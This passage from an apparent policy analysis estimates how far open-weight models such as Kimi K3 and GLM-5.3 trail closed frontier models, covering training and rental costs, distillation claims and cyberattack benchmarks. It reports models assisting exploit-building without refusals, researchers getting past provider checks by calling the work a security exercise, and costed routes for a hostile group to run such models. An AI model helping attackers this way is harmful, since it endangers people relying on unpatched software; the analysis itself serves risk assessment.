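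These sums exclude salaries and bought data. They also exclude any benefit Moonshot may have had from distillation, in which a stronger model's owner has in effect already paid for some of the training.

Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier should be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders what works, which would make the final run a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubts that copying helps poorer developers much, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. But those companies are trying to sell a competitive product year after year. A willing builder who wanted only one model, and didn't mind if it was a year out of date, could follow a published recipe and do less research. It's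 hard to say how much less, because developers' recipes tend to leave out the mistakes.

### Why cheaper training has not closed the gap

Training an AI system to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, yet the leading developers are still ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware price performance, the amount of calculation a dollar buys, determines the developer's compute budget, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency, how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of calculation, determines the resulting performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Combining the two gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Chips and methods both improve, so the same *i* yields a higher *p* each year.

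This has two consequences. First, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the *access effect*. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Second, a given investment buys better performance. This is the *performance effect*, and the largest spenders benefit from it as well.

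Epoch AI's table shows both effects. As an example of the access effect, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 with less than a sixth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, which scored 126. As an example of the performance effect at a single company, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 a year later with only about a quarter more compute than DeepSeek-V3.

Pilz, Heim and Brown then consider when three kinds of developer could reach a new ability, which they call Capability X. The large investors reach it first. After more improvement, a second group, such as smaller AI companies, can train a model with it, and eventually an individual can. By then the large investors have moved on to something better. If X is dangerous, the time available for everyone else to prepare is the period between the first developer reaching it and the thousandth doing so.

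According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Together these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If they held for language models, which is a big assumption, a capability that cost $500 million to train would cost $10 million after about three years and $1 million after about five.

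Leading developers keep spending more while others catch up. The cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer who started at $500 million would be spending $40 billion on a run after five years. Someone with a constant budget of $1 million could by then match the original $500 million model, but the leader would be outspending them 40,000 to one, up from 500 to one. Leaders also keep some methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 and almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

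A growing lead should help most against hacking. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that leading developers could use their models to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The access effect matters more than the size of the lead for biological threats.

### Who could train what

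Only the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, perhaps a few others, and states willing to spend tens of billions of dollars or take over a company's machines could train a frontier model. The first training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI recorded was for Grok 3, in February 2025. On current trends, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027, but training one won't be enough to put a developer at the frontier by then. No one known to be willing to build AI with dangerous goals can train at this level, though a government intent on extermination could if it ruled a rich enough country.

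Many more actors could pay for a training run near the frontier than for one at it. An effort the size of Kimi K2.5's, including experiments, would take 2,000 to 5,000 chips running for a year, if the earlier assumptions are about right. Hundreds of companies, most governments and a fair number of very rich people could pay for that. They would also need a capable team. Pilz, Heim and Brown stress that large training runs are difficult to engineer and that compute alone doesn't guarantee a good model. Such a team might be easier to find than a competent microbiologist was for Aum, because the team wouldn't have to know the purpose. Pre-training looks the same for a murderous AI as for a chatbot, and the builder could add the goal afterwards with a few trusted people.

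Even so, there is no public case of anyone with this much money who was willing to build AI with dangerous goals and interested in training a model. A cult with Aum's weapons budget, which ran to millions of dollars, might have been able to pay for one attempt at the final training run, but not for the experiments before it. The terrorist groups that use AI today have shown no sign of wanting to train their own models. This is less reassuring than the situation at the frontier, where cost alone rules out nearly everyone, because it depends on the fact that nobody with both the money and the intent to kill seems to have tried.

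Money is not much of a barrier well below the frontier. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, scored 119.5, about two points less than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Training it took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $600,000 at the rates in the table. Amateurs without Google's expert staff would probably waste several runs, but a group like Aum could afford that. The resulting model would be in roughly the same class as the one ChaosGPT's user rented, which was of little use for destroying humanity.

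Some specialised models cost even less to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that is less than $150 of computing. They warn that similar tools could help design biological weapons. The price of compute is not a barrier to training models of this kind, but data and expertise are.

But a willing builder who wants a general-purpose model would have little reason to pay for any of this, since Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K2.5. Pilz, Heim and Brown at first assume that people can use only models they train themselves, but drop the assumption later in the paper. Training from scratch makes sense only for a builder who needs something the released models lack.

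## Kimi K3: how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3, a much larger model than Kimi K2.5, as an online service on 16 July 2026. At first people could only rent it, and Moonshot could close their accounts. On 27 July the company published the weights, and anyone could then download the model, change it and run it without asking Moonshot. Someone willing to build AI with dangerous goals could have a model close to the best in the world without training one. Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the best closed models range from about two months to ten, depending on how the gap is measured.

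Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On many tests the gap was small. The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, gives K3 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.0% for Fable 5 and 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed by more on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, where K3 scored 23.4%, Fable 5 28.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%. Moonshot chose which tests to list, but Artificial Analysis, an outside company that tests models, also put K3 close to the top, scoring it at 57 and Fable 5 at 60 on 17 July.

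Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, 100 days after publishing K3's. According to The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company describes it as K3 with much more computing spent on post-training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that in Moonshot's own tests it scored 65.7% on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

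### Counting the days

A downloadable model's lag on a test is the time from the day a closed model first scored at least as high to the day the downloadable model's weights were published.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about language models, calculated how far several open-weight models trailed the best closed ones. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 3 December no better open-weight model had been published, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Anthropic by then had a newer model, Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

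Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. It scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at publication | Closed model already at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
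| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the matching closed model only for the last two. For the others, the table lists the OpenAI model released on the date implied by his figure.

If *D* were the day Moonshot began serving each model, K3 would be 84 days behind and K3.1 Pro only 52. The publication date is the right choice for a willing builder who wants to hold the weights, because Moonshot controls the model until then.

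The lag also measures only how old a level of ability was when an open-weight model reached it, which doesn't show how long the current frontier will stay out of reach. Nobody could know in December when someone would publish a model as good as Fable 5.2.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

The lag was longer in May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI counts it as the first open-weight model to catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about 14 months earlier. Two months later, Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap by Epoch AI's measure, roughly matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. The gap reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

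In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or seven points on its Capabilities Index, though the calculation gave 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year, with an average gap of eight points (90% interval 7 to 11).

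The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew. Before rounding, the rise was about half a month, well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and Epoch AI also changed its method. In October, it plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines across all the scores that both had reached. In May, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and measured how much earlier the best closed models had been at that level.

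In both cases Epoch AI allowed for noise in the scores. It resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open-weight models. In May, requiring a higher score outright would have raised the average lag from four months to six.

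Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the plausible ranges for the two models, 148–159 and 151–161, overlap so much that it's hard to be sure Gemini 3 Pro was better. The same kind of overlap explains why Llama 3.1 405B is 71 days behind in Raschka's figures and not behind at all in Epoch AI's.

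Averaging the lag over every day also gives a higher figure than measuring it only on release days. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If it had remained the best open-weight model until K3.1 Pro replaced it, the lag would have grown to 195 days by then and averaged 145 days, or nearly five months. The true average was probably lower, because Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that newer models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had been moving up the leaderboards. Raschka's estimate of two to six months and Epoch AI's estimate of four are therefore more consistent than they look.

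Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, reached a similar figure from different data. Its September 2026 report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the lag at 4.4 months. Mozilla used results from METR, a non-profit that rates models by how long a human expert takes to do the tasks they complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that the best closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that open-weight models were reaching the same length about four months later.

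Mozilla also estimated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, which is a reason to treat the fitted curves with some caution. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its estimate of a 4.4-month lag is no shorter than Epoch AI's.

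A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. The two models in the July comparison were only three points apart on Artificial Analysis's main index. In September, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, and K3 scored 44 while Anthropic's newly released Fable 5.1 scored 53. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, but K3 hadn't changed. The new tests and Anthropic's release made it look much further behind.

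### Private tests and private models

Epoch AI cautions that its May estimate could be too low, partly because open-weight developers may tune their models to public benchmarks. Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer may train on them by accident or practise on very similar ones. Private benchmarks keep all or most of their questions secret. Researchers who compared 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

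The researchers set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark. They suspect the gap is larger still in ordinary work, where closed developers have more paying customers to learn from.

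Some narrower tests also show a lag of more than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and at six to seven months for cyberattacks.

Private tests may exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service. They instead use other companies that host the model and promise not to keep the data, but these hosts sometimes run the model with subtle faults that lower its score. The questions are also not perfectly secret, and the known leaks favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and testers have had to send questions from ARC-AGI, another benchmark, to closed developers' services. Testers also tend to run more closed models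 than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky score.

It's unclear how much of the difference these problems explain. A willing builder wants a model that works on tasks its developer didn't prepare it for, so the private results are probably the better guide. A lag of roughly six to ten months therefore seems a fairer estimate than four. But the 17 benchmarks aren't enough to establish what has happened since K3.1 Pro.

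On tasks that trigger safeguards, an open-weight model could be more useful than a slightly stronger closed one. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42% and Fable 5 scored 35%. According to Moonshot's model card, Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. These appear to be cases where Anthropic's safeguards hand a request to a weaker model. Fable 5 might have beaten K3 without them, but a willing builder who rents Fable 5 gets the fallbacks too, so the lower score is the relevant one for that person.

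Epoch AI notes that closed developers hold back some of their most capable models for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its table includes one example, a mathematical research system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 but didn't release. Raschka adds that developers may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. The true lag behind the best existing model is therefore longer than any published estimate, by an unknown amount. This matters most for hacking, where software companies could use an unreleased model to fix weaknesses before an attacker with K3.1 Pro found them.

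### What it takes to run a model this large

Most people couldn't use K3 if they downloaded it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of which Moonshot stores in a four-bit format. The whole download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on a portable hard drive. But to run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips.

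Like K2.5, K3 divides much of its network into experts. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, plus two that are always on, so only 104 billion weights are active at a time. This reduces the calculation needed per token but barely reduces the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the other experts. Just holding the weights would take 49 high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

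Running K3 takes at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, according to the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, explains that the model runs more efficiently when many chips can exchange data quickly. Moonshot's recommendation is therefore meant for a company serving many customers, and a small group with a single purpose could manage with fewer chips. Mozilla's report describes K3 as an open model that most people who have it cannot run.

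That is true of most people, but a group with some money could rent what it needs. Three servers with eight H100s each together have 1.92 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some working space. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for training runs, the servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. K3 would run slowly on these older chips, but a group with Aum's millions could rent them for years. The same money would barely have paid for one attempt at training K2.5.

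Renting is also quick. Hyperstack says it had K3 answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software on 28 July, the day after Moonshot published the weights. The company is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible. A customer who rents chips this way controls the weights and can fine-tune them. The rental company can still cut the customer off, but it usually sees much less of the customer's activity than a developer sees of the requests sent to its own model.

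People who don't want to manage chips can pay someone else to run the model. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, when the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $15 per million tokens of output. Fable costs $50 for the same amount, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Users of these services don't hold the weights, but Moonshot can't ban them, and anyone refused by one host can try another.

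A person working alone at home has to use a weaker model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. In Mozilla's figures, which use an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model that fit on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top score, and the best that fit on a single chip scored 40, about 23 points below.

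The lag depends on the budget. Someone who can spend $35,000 a month is a few months behind by Raschka's and Epoch AI's measurements, or perhaps longer, as private tests suggest. Someone with a gaming computer has been up to a year behind. Epoch AI's finding predates K3, and small models may not keep up as well now that the largest ones need a room full of equipment. But a model a year behind in late 2026 still matched the best models of late 2025, which were far better than the one ChaosGPT's user had rented.

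### Did Moonshot copy its way to the frontier?

One possible reason for the short lag is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this with its models. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) puts the alleged total at 16 million exchanges, of which Anthropic attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot. In April the White House issued a memorandum on what it called adversarial distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai quotes the memorandum's claim that companies based in China were engaged in "deliberate, industrial-scale" copying of American models, using proxy accounts to avoid detection.

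Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation against K3 on 22 July, between its launch and the release of its weights. He wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and of obtaining restricted NVIDIA servers in Thailand. Three American security agencies repeated the distillation claim in a joint advisory in September.

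China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second point is fair. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 for some of the early post-training of its Inkling model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that "legitimate" distillation plays a vital role in open innovation.

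Mozilla's report calls the claim about K3 "asserted, and unshown". That seems right, since Kratsios said he had information but didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders check the claim.

Even if he is correct, copying Fable can explain only part of K3's ability. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot was selling K3 37 days later. Pre-training a model of that size takes weeks or months, so unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable, it had probably finished most of K3's pre-training before it could collect any of Fable's outputs. Moonshot could still have used those outputs to improve K3's post-training, and it could have copied older Claude models earlier.

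The February figures also suggest that any copying mattered mainly in post-training. If the 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each (an invented figure), they totalled 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15 trillion in K2.5's additional training. Post-training needs far less data, and researchers have got good results there with as few as 1,000 examples, so millions of answers from a better model could help a great deal. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without another company's outputs.

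If distillation accounts for much of the short lag, Anthropic and OpenAI could lengthen it by catching more of the accounts that copy their models, or by keeping their best models private for longer. Otherwise, these measures would do little to hold back people who would build AI with dangerous goals. Either way, they would not affect the models that people have already downloaded.

### What happens if Moonshot stops

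People who would use open-weight models to build AI with dangerous goals depend on others to publish those models. Few companies publish models this good, and those that do can stop. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the leading open-weight model in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the larger ones closed.

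Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much the lag depends on Moonshot. Had it kept K3.1 Pro closed, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been at least as good as Amazon's Ergo, which matched a level that was then 177 days old. The lag would have been at most six months instead of three. That is a real difference, but a six-month lag would hardly put the frontier out of willing builders' reach. A Chinese decision to stop publishing models also wouldn't by itself have ended the supply, since Amazon is American. Ergo only came out on 1 December, though, so this may not hold for a typical month.

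Moonshot has commercial reasons to publish K3's weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that doing so spreads K3 beyond the company's own computers and helps Moonshot compete with American developers who keep their weights private. These reasons might weaken as the company grows. Its annual recurring revenue passed $200 million around the time of its funding round in May, according to Fortune, and $1 billion in August, according to Mint. Mint also reports that Moonshot may list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Investors might then question letting other companies sell its best product.

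The licence already shows some of this pressure. Willison notes that Kimi K2's licence only required large commercial users to display the model's name. Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to AI models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot. These terms protect Moonshot's income, but they wouldn't stop someone planning a mass killing from using the model.

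Competitors might fill the gap if Moonshot stopped. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion weights, and that DeepSeek and Meituan, a delivery company, had already built models with 1.6 trillion. But governments could stop all of the Chinese companies at once. Callahan claims, without giving a source, that China's Ministry of Commerce has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreigners' access to model weights. The Trump administration says it supports open-weight models, but it is also threatening Moonshot.

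If every company stopped releasing downloadable models tomorrow, the lag would grow by a day each day, and K3.1 Pro would be more than 15 months behind by December 2027. But it would still be as capable as when Moonshot released it, and willing builders who had saved a copy could keep using it. Stopping releases would therefore hinder hackers more than it would hinder people trying to grow a known pathogen.

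A company can also publish a model and hold back part of its ability. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want to release an open-weight model that was as good at cyberattacks as it could be. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the published model solved 81% of the problems, and a version trained without these precautions solved 90.5%. No outsider has confirmed the result, and 81% is still high. But it means an open-weight model can be three months behind in general and further behind in the abilities a willing builder would most want.

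## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: the same gap measured on cyberattacks

An open-weight model that trails the best closed models by about four months in general could trail by more or less in a harmful ability. Hacking is the harmful ability that outsiders have measured most closely, partly because testers can build a fake company network and measure how far a model gets into it. Several groups measured it in 2026, and their estimates of the lag range from four to seven months. Most of their results concern two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GLM-5.3 (August 2026).

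### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first public estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The estimate used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a specific skill such as finding flaws in software. Eighteen required a technical background but little security experience, 25 required one to three years' experience as a specialist, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

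At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In similar tests that AISI had privately run, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

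AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The second weakness would be worse for a willing builder who wants an AI to pursue a goal for weeks without help.

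The lag seems to have shrunk since 2025, but the old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on two models. AISI's test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model would probably do worse against a real company. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so an attacker might pay more or less.

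Low prices matter if spending more makes a model more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's measure of task length to hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex could do tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million. Lyptus found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the larger budget matched about ten months of progress. It put the lag of open-weight models at 5.7 months. If those models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up for the lag by spending more, though a defender with a closed model could spend more too. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 with up to 100 million tokens available, which suggests that extra spending doesn't always help.

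The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On these figures, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

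But in those four months, AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps ever, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't show whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump.

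CAISI ran the closed models with their providers' filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks used to test its refusals.

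### Kimi K3, then GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published its weights. On the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the strongest publicly available closed models had succeeded in six or seven. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, as TechInformed explains, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

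K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, where it scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests, but they concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

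The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than expected from its general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, copied models should trail by more in dangerous abilities than in general ones. However, a developer can also train hacking ability directly, as Z.ai did within weeks of the K3 test.

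GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it entirely through post-training. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws, and it also got better at exploiting them. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says this hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic offers to vetted organisations without its hacking safeguards, scored 78.0%. At finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, with 84.5% against 83.8%. When Baptista and Chen reported these figures for Reuters on 14 August, nobody outside Z.ai had verified them.

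Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that comparable models had arrived. It had predicted that many companies would have such models within six to twelve months. Earlier in the summer, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep had said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has reason to make the model's release look reckless. But twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

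In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. That gap is longer than the four months it estimated for general ability, but close to the six months it found with a stricter count.

A group that wanted its own copy of the weights could run GLM-5.3 more easily than Kimi K3, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, just over a quarter as many. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on two eight-H100 servers. Renting both servers would cost $32 an hour at the earlier rate of $2 per GPU-hour, or about $23,000 a month.

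### From a published fix to a working attack

The most worrying result so far comes from an experiment on real software. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update containing it. During this interval, called the *patch gap*, an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can use it to attack people who don't have the update yet. This used to take a lot of time and skill.

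Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, from only the information available when each version came out. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked them.

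The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 preparing the Firefox experiment, so an attacker starting from nothing might pay far more than $1,000 for the first success. They also spent about $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied partly on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Even so, a group with a fraction of Aum Shinrikyo's money could afford this.

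Anthropic had run a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The two experiments differ too much to compare their success rates. But in April Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and by the end of August anyone could download a model able to do some of the same work.

Firefox also shows how much early access can help defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* describes Mozilla's argument that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, and that they lose it when every flaw takes little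 effort to find. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly. In Epoch AI's experiment, Mozilla had written the fixes but had not yet got them to users.

### What a few months are worth

When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, its developer can give access to the people who maintain important software, so they can fix what it finds before attackers have anything as good. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued for adapting to the spread of AI capabilities. Adaptation is attractive because people only have to be ready when a capability spreads, without having to stop it from spreading. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt at such adaptation. It gave trusted defenders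 access to Mythos Preview and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Critics reply that attackers adapt faster than many of their victims. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment to unlock them, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast.

Simple arithmetic shows who benefits from the lag. If a defender needs *R* months to fix a weakness and the lag is *L* months, the defender is exposed for *R* − *L* months, or not at all if *R* is smaller. Suppose a browser maker needs one month. It is safe whether the lag is seven months or four. A hospital that needs a year is exposed for five months with the longer lag and eight with the shorter one. A small firm that never replaces its old software stays exposed, whatever the lag. (The repair times are invented, and the sum assumes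 that everyone starts work on the day the closed model gains the ability. Most small firms won't hear about it.)

Better closed models do little for a defender who doesn't use them. K3 was far behind the American models in July, but Anthropic's stronger model didn't make a small company with weak security any safer from K3. For such a company, the absolute capability of the downloadable model matters, and that can't fall once people have copies. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

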